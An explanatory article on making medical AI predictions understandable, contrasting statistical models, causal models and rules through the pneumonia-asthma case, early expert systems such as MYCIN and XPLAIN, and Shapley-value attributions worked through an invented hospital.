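# Explaining AI predictions by combining causal models, statistical models and symbolic rules

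## What do a statistical model, a causal model and a set of rules each explain?

Software that predicts something about a patient, such as the risk of dying from pneumonia, usually uses a statistical model, a program that learns from past records which outcomes go with which inputs. Neural networks are statistical models, and so is logistic regression, a standard method in medical research that adds up a weight for each finding. Some systems also contain a causal model, which is a graph of what causes what, with a mechanism for each variable. Others contain rules, which are written statements of the form IF conditions THEN conclusion that a program applies. A system that uses at least two of the three is a hybrid system. Researchers call it neuro-symbolic when it combines a neural network with rules or logic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026)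 defines the neuro-symbolic field by its combination of machine learning with formal reasoning.

People build hybrid systems partly in the hope of better explanations. A doctor looking at a risk score may want to know why the system produced that number, why patients like this one die, or why it would be acceptable to act on the advice. A statistical model can at best explain the number. Explaining the deaths requires a causal model, and explaining why the advice is acceptable to act on requires rules or something that serves the same purpose. A pneumonia study from the 1990s shows what can go wrong when someone mistakes the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another.

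### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project based at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. The methods included a neural network, logistic regression, a program that learns rules from data, and two methods designed to discover causal structure. Each method learned from the records of 9,847 patients and then predicted which of the other 4,352 would survive, using findings from around the time of admission.

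On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The pattern was in the records because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a program that used this pattern to choose patients for home treatment would have sent home people who badly needed the hospital.

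The project's neural networks had presumably learned the same thing, but nobody could look inside them to check. The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, where a person can find the weight on asthma and change its sign.

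Caruana and colleagues report that the neural networks were clearly more accurate on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the lead was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the actual decision, the share of deaths among patients whom a model had predicted to survive. On that measure, all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. So for these patients, at least, caution seems to have sacrificed little accuracy.

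Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model, a generalized additive model, on the same patients. It draws a separate risk curve for each finding and adds the curves together, so a person can inspect each one. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get care earlier or more of it. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. In a 2017 abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the old rule learner happened to produce no rule about chest pain, while the neural network had probably learned the pattern without this being visible.

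The intensive-care explanation is a causal hypothesis, and it may not be complete. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that asthmatics tend to seek help sooner. There is also some evidence that asthmatics die less often even when all the patients compared are already in intensive care. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a 2021 study of severe sepsis, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. These are raw rates for a different illness, so they don't refute the explanation for pneumonia, but they suggest that asthmatics in hospital records may differ from other patients in more than whether they are admitted to intensive care.

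### What feature attribution adds

Caruana and colleagues' model can also explain a single prediction. Each finding contributes a positive or negative risk score. The model adds these scores to a baseline and converts the total into a probability. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, and a score of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Sorting the scores shows which findings moved a patient's prediction most.

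A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the prediction. Most models can't be split into a simple sum with one term per input. For those, the best-known method, SHAP, computes attributions from the Shapley value, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes as a feature's average impact on the prediction.

Even an accurate attribution of this kind can mislead a doctor, because it describes the model and not the patient's body. Das and Tan (2026) write in *From Signals to Causes* that attributions in general indicate which inputs influence a prediction without explaining why those inputs matter clinically. Caruana and colleagues write that their own model is not causal and that human experts have to infer the causes behind the associations.

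### An invented hospital

A small example with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. One in ten pneumonia patients at a hospital has asthma, and among patients with the same asthma status, chance alone decides who gets intensive care.

| Invented example | Share who get intensive care | Death risk in intensive care | Death risk outside it | Observed death risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
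| Asthma (10% of patients) | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| No asthma (90% of patients) | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

The last column is a weighted average. For asthmatics it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, and for everyone else 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%. A statistical model with asthma as its only input will learn these two figures. An attribution will then correctly show that asthma lowered the prediction. Yet asthma raises the risk at each level of care, from 4% to 5% in intensive care and from 12% to 30% outside it.

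Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term, which would give every patient the overall average of about 10.1%. For an asthmatic, that is safer than 7.5%, but it is still only a third of the 30% that a doctor thinking of withholding intensive care needs to know about. They also suggest having an expert redraw the curve by hand, which works if the expert has the right number from another source.

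### The causal model, in equations

A structural causal model writes down how each variable gets its value. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables that come from outside the model, the variables inside it, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background. For the invented hospital, let u, v and w be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They stand for everything that the model leaves out. Then:

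- Asthma = 1 if u ≤ 0.10, otherwise 0
- Care = 1 if v ≤ 0.20 + 0.70 × Asthma, otherwise 0
- Death = 1 if w ≤ r(Asthma, Care), otherwise 0

Here Care = 1 means intensive care, and r is the death risk from the table, so r(1, 0) = 0.30. The graph for these equations has arrows from asthma to care, from asthma to death, and from care to death.

Running the equations unchanged produces simulated records like the hospital's. In these records, 7.5% of patients with asthma die. This is the observational probability P(Death | Asthma = 1).

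An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. To predict what would happen if the hospital closed its intensive care unit, we replace the equation for Care with Care = 0 and leave the other equations alone. In the changed model, 30% of asthmatics die. This probability is written P(Death | Asthma = 1, do(Care = 0)), where "do" marks the replaced equation. The 7.5% and 30% figures describe the same patients and differ only in the care those patients receive.

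Observing and intervening also give different estimates of the benefit of intensive care. In the hospital's records, 4.3% of patients in intensive care die, compared with 12.2% of those outside it, a gap of about 8 points. If the hospital gave intensive care to everyone, 4.1% would die, and if it gave it to no one, 13.8% would, a gap of nearly 10 points. The records understate the benefit because the hospital already sends most of its most vulnerable patients to intensive care, so the patients outside it are mostly the less vulnerable.

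In this causal model, nothing causes both asthma and death, so the risk of death would also be 7.5% if we could give a patient asthma and leave the hospital's practices unchanged. Asthma does lower the risk of death, through the care it triggers, so the statistical model didn't quite confuse correlation with causation. The problem is that it predicted the outcome under the old admission policy, and the doctors wanted to use that prediction to change the policy.

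Observational data can even be misleading about the direction of a treatment's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues build a model in which a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms those who don't. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if no one were.

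### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular patient if something had been different. Suppose an asthmatic patient in the invented hospital died without being treated in intensive care. The counterfactual question is whether intensive care would have saved this patient.

Because the patient died, w must have been at most 0.30. If we keep that limit and set Care = 1, the last equation gives death only if w is at most 0.05. Values above 0.05 make up 83% of the range from 0 to 0.30, so intensive care would have saved the patient with a probability of 83%.

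This answer assumes that one number w determines the patient's outcome at both levels of care, which cannot be tested with any data from the hospital. If a separate random number determined the outcome at each level, the table and the results of any experiment on care would stay the same, but the answer would rise to 95%. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that observational data almost always leave questions about interventions open, and that even complete knowledge of interventions almost always leaves some counterfactual questions open. A claim that a different treatment would have saved the patient therefore relies on an assumed mechanism as well as on statistics.

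The full causal model can answer all of these queries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model entails the truth value or the probability of counterfactual claims, and it predicts the effects of interventions. However, someone has to specify the model correctly.

### Predicting the right thing

Cooper and colleagues state that using their models to send patients home requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma is a case where this assumption fails. They add that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, and that such a trial would be unethical.

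Without a trial, one can still have the statistical model estimate something more useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes models that estimate a separate risk for each available decision. In the invented hospital, such a model would estimate two risks for an asthmatic, 5% with intensive care and 30% without, instead of a single 7.5%. The 25-point difference is the benefit of the care, compared with 8 points for other patients.

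The usual recipe for the risk without treatment is to train only on people who did not get the treatment. In symbols, with T for treatment, X for the patient's findings and Y(0) for the outcome without treatment:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The doctor wants the left side, and a program can compute the right side. They are equal only if treatment is unrelated to prognosis among patients with the same recorded findings, and if some patients with those findings went untreated. The invented hospital meets both conditions by construction, though even there only 100 patients in every 10,000 are asthmatics outside intensive care. In a real hospital, asthmatics outside intensive care would probably be the mildest cases, so their death rate would make staying out of intensive care look safer than it is.

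This step is easy to skip. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code for risk prediction where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. In the healthcare task, the target was a patient's expected costs without a special care programme. None of the 180 responses from older models corrected for the programme's effect, and only 3 of the 150 from newer models did. Another 60 of those 150 described the problem in their explanation but did not correct it in the code. When the request described in plain language how the programme affects outcomes, the newer models made the correction 99% of the time.

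Cholesterol is a present-day counterpart to the asthma example. Serious illness lowers cholesterol while raising the risk of death, and patients at high risk take statins, which also lower it, so high cholesterol can look harmless or even protective in hospital records. In *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a reduction in blood lipids in a cohort of American adults. Unconstrained machine-learning models predicted that this would raise the risk for between 46% and 100% of participants. Lai and colleagues restricted their own model's weights to ranges from published studies. It predicted that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L would multiply the risk of cardiovascular death by 0.865, close to the 0.86 for vascular death found in pooled randomised trials. Some of that agreement presumably comes from the constraints,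 since the ranges are based on earlier research on the same risk factors.

### Rules, learned and written

The rule learner in the Pittsburgh project produced statements that a doctor could read at a glance. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, print two of them:

- IF age is below 23 AND blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 THEN low risk
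- IF systolic blood pressure is below 60 THEN high risk

When rules disagreed about a patient, the program took a weighted vote, and when no rule applied, it chose "high risk". Such a program can record the steps it took to reach its output. This record, called a trace, shows exactly which rules applied.

But these rules were learned from data, so they are a statistical model in a readable form. The rule "IF asthma THEN lower risk" reflects the old admission policy, just as the weights in a neural network would. Readability is valuable because it let people catch the mistake, but it didn't make the rule true of asthma itself.

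A person can write a rule from medical knowledge, such as this invented one: IF the patient has pneumonia AND has asthma THEN do not recommend home treatment before a doctor has reviewed the case. The rule limits what the software may advise, whatever score the statistical model produces. It contains no probability and describes no mechanism.

Limits of this kind involve value judgements that cannot be derived from patient records. The clinicians working with Ambrosino and colleagues wanted about 99% of the patients labelled "low risk" to survive. To reach that level, the program had to treat labelling a patient who died "low risk" as 30 times as serious an error as labelling a survivor "high risk". The resulting rules put 35% of patients in the low-risk group. They met the clinicians' goal, but their overall accuracy was 45%, compared with 90% when both errors were weighted equally.

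Rules also leave a lot unexplained. Chiatti and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The rules of Go determine which moves it may consider, and a neural network picks among them, but the program cannot explain why a particular move is promising. Similarly, a medical rule can show that some advice is permitted without showing that it is the best available.

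### One patient, three answers

Suppose a patient with asthma and pneumonia arrives at the invented hospital, where a hybrid system predicts a 7.5% risk of death and advises against home treatment. The advice seems to make no sense, because the risk is below average.

The statistical model gives a score of 7.5% because the patient has asthma, which lowers the score. This explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that the stated reason is the one that determined the output. The causal model explains why patients like this die and what would prevent it. It gives a 30% risk of death without intensive care and 5% with it, so the low score depends on treatment that the patient has not had yet. The set of rules explains why the advice is acceptable, which is that it complies with the written rule about asthma.

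The answers are compatible when each is matched to its own question. But if a screen shows only the attribution, a busy doctor may read "asthma: lowers risk" as a medical fact. The rule doesn't state why caution is needed, so a doctor who wants to know whether it should apply to someone whose only asthma was in childhood has to go back to the causal explanation. Whether these explanations justify the advice or only rationalise it afterwards depends on how the system reached its output.

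This kind of software is called clinical decision support. It gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, and the clinician decides what to do.

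## Why did early medical expert systems need causal knowledge behind their rules?

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules that experts have helped to write. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, was one of the first in medicine. It asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. Its builders wanted doctors to be able to question the advice, so they added commands that displayed the rules behind it. But seeing the rules gave a doctor no reason to believe them. Over the following decade, several researchers tried to provide that reason, mostly by adding causal knowledge.

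### What MYCIN could show

One of MYCIN's rules is roughly "IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) AND round, THEN it is probably *Neisseria*", with a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that experts chose using their own judgement, not patient records.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN tried more rules or prompted the doctor for it. It stored every goal in a tree, with the rules it had tried and the reason any of them had failed.

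In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands, WHY and HOW, that read from this tree. If MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor can type WHY to see the rule that MYCIN is trying to apply: the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up the tree to the larger goal of identifying the organism. HOW moves down the tree and shows the rule that established a fact, or the number of the question that the doctor answered earlier.

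MYCIN's programmers built all its rules from about 60 standard parts, each with a template for translating it into English. The trace therefore showed the same rules that had determined the conclusion.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and got stuck on a short rule that forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under about eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words meant but not understanding why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people don't want. A doctor could ask MYCIN to display the rule but not the reason for it, because the system contained only the rule.

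In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an analysis first published in 1983, Clancey argues that the reason behind a rule matters even when the rule is right, because people who know the reason also know when to break the rule. A doctor who knows that a drug is ruled out for children because it blackens their teeth may still prescribe it if the infection might kill the child. Clancey also describes a kind of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. When cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, rules about where patients had travelled were no help, because freak winds had carried the organisms to the patients. Someone who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases.

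Clancey had found the gap while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The rules left out the facts that justify them, which he calls support knowledge, and the reasons for doing things in a particular order. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17 so that the program won't ask about a child's drinking, but nothing distinguishes this check from the medical clauses in the same rule. When MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another, it was often only because somebody had entered that rule first.

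Some rules are common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant, and pointing this out is enough to support them. Rules based on a causal argument need more support. One such rule is that if a patient with bacterial meningitis takes corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4) or one of two other bacteria. The argument is that steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

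The experts had good reason to leave such arguments out. The steps between steroids and *E. coli* are the same for nearly every patient, so a program can get the right answer without them. Doctors seem to skip them too. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken.

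He therefore advised against just rewriting the rules as chains of causes. Some of the links are unobservable, such as how a bacterium entered the body, and doctors tend to infer that route from the diagnosis. In his view, doctors mostly diagnose by direct association and use causal arguments afterwards to check that everything fits. The causal knowledge would therefore have to be kept alongside the rules and would partly duplicate them.

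Clancey tried this on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He wrote a program that fitted each rule into a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program's explanation was that alcoholics can breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that their defences are weak. Most rules supported only one step of the story, and the reader had to supply the others.

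An explanation for a rule can be satisfying without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember a sound rule. By 1993 Clancey considered support knowledge a record of why people had designed a rule the way they did, and no longer an objective proof that the rule is correct. He pointed out that any number of rationalisations are possible for or against the same rule.

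### A smaller dose, for no stated reason

William Swartout was working on a similar problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a harmful dose is not much larger than a useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. The program lowered the dose for patients with signs of sensitivity, such as high calcium or low potassium in the blood.

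In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. He recorded these sessions but did not formally analyse them (Swartout, 1983, *XPLAIN*). Some questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. Others asked for a justification, such as why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program's own questions also confused users. One wasn't sure whether kidney function counts as "stable" if it is abnormal but not changing.

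The old advisor could answer only the questions about method, by translating its code into English. For calcium, it printed that if the level is above 10, or if the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, it sets the reduction factor to 0.75 and adds high calcium to its list of reasons. Otherwise it sets the factor to 1.00. A doctor can work out from this that the dose will fall by a quarter, but not what calcium has to do with digitalis. The printout for an underactive thyroid was worse, because the step that mattered, setting a factor to 0.67, appeared in the middle of three record-keeping steps that would mean nothing to a doctor.

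One simple remedy was to write explanatory sentences in advance and attach them to the code. Swartout objected that somebody could change the code without changing the sentences, and that the programmers would have to anticipate every question. He thought the underlying problem was that the programmers had used medical knowledge to write the program but left that knowledge out of it, much as a recipe lists baking powder but not its purpose. His solution was to have another program write the advisor from the medical knowledge and record how it did so.

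### How XPLAIN derives a rule

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, introduced this system, XPLAIN. It starts from two separate bodies of knowledge.

The domain model is a graph of causal links. In it, high calcium, low potassium and more digitalis each lead to increased automaticity, which means that parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker tend to start setting the pace. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The graph marks fibrillation as dangerous but contains no advice on avoiding it.

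The advice comes from domain principles, which are general methods with blanks in them. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxic effects has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate drug toxicity.
- **Domain rationale:** look for any finding that causes a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Prototype method:** IF the finding is present THEN reduce the dose, otherwise maintain it.

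An automatic programmer, called the Writer, starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into smaller goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it selects the principle above and searches the domain model for findings that match the rationale. High calcium matches because it and digitalis both increase automaticity. The Writer inserts this finding into the principle to produce a rule: IF calcium is high THEN reduce the dose of digitalis. Low potassium matches in the same way and produces a separate rule. The Writer keeps splitting goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

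It also has to decide what happens to a patient with both findings. It checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other, since otherwise the patient would get two reductions for one underlying problem. It also checks that the two effects at least add up. If so, it applies the reductions one after the other, and it multiplies instead of subtracting so that the dose can never become negative:

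new dose = old dose × (calcium factor) × (potassium factor)

Each factor is below 1 if the finding is present and equal to 1 if it is not.

The Writer saves a tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure, running from "administer digitalis" at the top down to the basic operations. It also saves the matches that produced each step. When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why", a text generator finds the relevant step in the tree and turns the matching principle and causal links into sentences. These explain that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the system reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same about calcium, the answer is shorter and notes the similarity to potassium. Tags on the record-keeping steps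 keep them out of explanations for doctors, but a programmer can still see them.

This explanation justifies the rule in a way that MYCIN's traces did not. It is also more closely tied to the program than Clancey's stories about meningitis, because XPLAIN derived the rule from the causal links that the explanation cites. If someone deleted the link from calcium to automaticity and ran the Writer again, the calcium rule would disappear along with its explanation. The link is therefore the actual reason for the rule, although it could still be medically wrong.

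### What the causal links did and did not justify

Building the domain model exposed a medical mistake in the old advisor, which treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, like high calcium. But myxedema did not pass the Writer's check that effects are additive. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculates excretion. The old trace correctly showed a factor of 0.67 for myxedema but gave no sign of the mistake.

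However, XPLAIN could justify only the decision to reduce a dose of digitalis, not the size of the reduction. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium is 13, which is above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. The old advisor used a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75, which would have given about 0.19. The links in the domain model have no numerical weights, so the model gives no reason to prefer one factor over the other. The Writer got such numbers by prompting the developer.

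Swartout also admits that XPLAIN could not explain the checks it made before combining two reductions, even though whether two effects add up is partly a medical question. He had rebuilt only portions of the old advisor, and had not yet written the parts that assess whether the drug is working and model its excretion.

### Explanations for beginners and experts

A full causal chain can be too long for one reader and too elementary for another. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes work that Wallis and Shortliffe first published in 1982. They gave each concept in a causal network one score for complexity and another for importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and two points above it. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's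 expertise, and it always mentioned both ends of the chain.

Their example is how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones:

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Shown at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
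| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes |

The beginner reads that the overactive gland raises blood calcium and that this causes the stones. High blood calcium would normally be too simple to mention to the more expert user, but the system includes it because of its importance score. Either user can ask for more detail. The system shortens the explanation only by leaving out steps, so a short version is still an accurate summary of the chain. However, a system developer had to assign all the scores by hand.

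Wallis and Shortliffe also distinguish rules that run from cause to effect from rules that run from effect to cause. If a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down, a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the amniotic fluid. A doctor who finds bilirubin there has to reason backwards to the cause. To explain that inference, the program first describes how the breakdown produces bilirubin, then lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood getting into the fluid after an injury, so the doctor can see why the conclusion is uncertain.

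### A causal model of one patient

XPLAIN's domain model describes digitalis in general and is the same for every patient. *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis* (Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz, 1981) describes ABEL, a partly completed program meant to work out what is causing what in a particular patient with disturbances in the body's acids and salts. The researchers had concluded from studying clinicians that such a program must consider a case at several levels of detail to combine an overall view of the illness with the detailed physiology.

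Diarrhoea and vomiting can each lower a patient's potassium. *Causal Representation of Patient Illness for Electrolyte and Acid-Base Diagnosis* (Patil, 1981) compares how two earlier diagnostic programs handled low potassium in a patient who had diarrhoea and might also have been vomiting. Once INTERNIST-I had attributed the low potassium to diarrhoea, it no longer counted it as evidence of vomiting. PIP attributed all of the low potassium to diarrhoea, then counted all of it again as evidence of vomiting. Neither program could conclude that diarrhoea explained only part of the loss and that something else must explain the rest, which would give a doctor a reason to keep looking.

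ABEL used its causal model both to describe the patient's illness and to choose which questions to ask next (Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz, 1982, *Information Acquisition in Diagnosis*). This approach depends on a good understanding of physiology. Patil notes that where disease mechanisms are not well understood, physicians themselves rely mainly on which findings occur together.

### Explaining after the problem is solved

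XPLAIN and ABEL keep the explanation close to the reasoning, whereas *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) separates them. The expert system first solves the problem by any suitable method. A separate problem-solving process, with its own knowledge, then constructs a line of explanation that leads to the same conclusion.

Wick and Thompson (1992) write in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations were far more suitable for the engineers who maintain a system than for the people who use it, because they were little more than traces listing detailed steps. The old digitalis printout supports this. The steps that find an answer efficiently may also be confusing as an explanation, and people who explain their own decisions rarely go through every dead end.

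The first drawback is extra work, because the explaining program needs enough knowledge to reach the conclusion through its own reasoning. Swartout had considered a similar program that would examine finished code and work out the principles behind it. He expected it to need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, with the added difficulty that more than one principle might fit the same code.

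A separate explainer may also misrepresent how the program reached its advice. If the old digitalis advisor had one with up-to-date physiology, it could explain that a patient with myxedema needs a smaller dose because the kidneys are removing the drug slowly. This explanation would be medically sound and clearer than the trace, but it would hide the advisor's mistaken reason for reducing the dose, so nobody would have cause to correct it. Such an explanation is post hoc, meaning that it is generated afterwards by a process that did not produce the output. It can contain good reasons for the advice, but it is a poor tool for finding faults in the program.

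Swartout suggested a milder version of this, in which XPLAIN might keep old, simpler versions of its programs and use them to tell "white lies", as a teacher does by giving a simplified account first. An early version of the advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium was below a threshold, while a later one used a sliding scale. A user could learn the threshold version first and then be told how the real one differs. This correction lets the user compare the simplified account with the actual reasoning, which a reconstruction alone does not.

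### Missing tests and missing data

*Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) cites a study in which physicians rated explanation as the most important requirement for a system that gives medical advice, and adds that few expert systems gave acceptable explanations. But doctors may want explanations without making better decisions because of them. Swartout's sessions in 1979 showed which questions people ask, but Swartout answered them himself. He reported no test of the explanations that XPLAIN later produced, and Wallis and Shortliffe reported none for their prototype, which could not yet accept questions in ordinary English. A controlled test would have compared doctors who saw the causal explanation with doctors who saw only the factor of 0.75, and counted how often each group noticed a wrong dose.

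These systems also did not learn from patient records. This protected them from mistakes like learning that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly, but their numbers came from people's estimates, which could be hard to interpret. According to Clancey, MYCIN's certainty factors mixed how probable a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment, so the 0.4 for *E. coli* does not mean a 40% chance.

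A causal graph does not remove the need for data here. To calculate how likely it is that bilirubin in the amniotic fluid comes from the breakdown of fetal blood cells, one can use Bayes' theorem:

P(breakdown | bilirubin) = P(bilirubin | breakdown) × P(breakdown) / P(bilirubin)

The denominator adds up the contributions of all the possible causes, so calculating it requires knowing how common each cause is and how often it produces bilirubin. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that these figures were usually unavailable for medical problems and vary with location and how patients were selected. They thought it more realistic to ask the expert for the final number directly.

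## How can a causal model explain a statistical prediction?

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s gave reasons for their conclusions but had few reliable numbers. A statistical model trained on patient records produces a number without a reason. A causal model can help to supply one, which might explain either why the software produced that number or why the patient is likely to have a particular outcome.

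A factor can change a prediction without affecting the predicted outcome at all. In the causal model that Das and Tan use for lung cancer screening, risk factors such as smoking affect the disease, and the disease affects both the CT scan and the patient's outcome. The scanner affects only the image. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its software may start predicting higher risks for the same patients. The new scanner correctly explains the higher predictions, even though it doesn't cause cancer, and whoever maintains the software needs to know about its effect.

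Versions of feature attribution differ in what they explain, and the invented hospital is small enough to compare them by hand. Suppose the hospital's statistical model now takes two inputs, asthma and intensive care, and has learned the death risks exactly. For asthmatics, the risk is 5% in intensive care and 30% outside it. For everyone else, it is 4% in intensive care and 12% outside it. The average prediction over all patients is 10.11%, so the prediction for an asthmatic in intensive care differs from the average by −5.11 percentage points. An attribution has to divide this difference between asthma and intensive care.

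### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a prediction, the players are the inputs. The credit for input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The result is the average change in the expected prediction when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

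With two inputs there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

φ(asthma) = ½ × [v(asthma) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(care)]

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four properties and notes that only this formula has all four. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits. An input that never changes v gets no credit, and two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal credit.

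The method still needs a way to fill in unknown inputs when calculating v, because a program can't run with blanks. In the invented hospital, every version of the method gives 10.11% for v(nothing) and 5% for v(both). The versions differ only in their values for v(asthma) and v(care), and in which orders they count.

### Ordinary Shapley values

The ordinary version fills in a missing input from its distribution among all patients, whatever the known inputs are. Across the whole hospital, 27% of patients get intensive care (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%). So:

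- v(asthma) = 0.27 × 5% + 0.73 × 30% = 23.25%
- v(care) = 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.1%
- φ(asthma) = ½ × (23.25 − 10.11) + ½ × (5 − 4.1) = +7.0 points
- φ(care) = ½ × (4.1 − 10.11) + ½ × (5 − 23.25) = −12.1 points

The calculation gives asthma a large positive credit, which looks medically sensible. But it assumes that asthmatics get intensive care only 27% of the time, when at this hospital they get it 90% of the time.

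That assumption is right when the goal is only to learn how the program responds to its inputs. Typing "asthma" into the program does not change the entry for intensive care, so the inputs should be varied separately. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, attribute this argument to Dominik Janzing and colleagues. The resulting terminology is confusing, because the literature often calls these ordinary values "interventional", after interventions on the program's inputs, although they ignore every causal link between the patient's characteristics.

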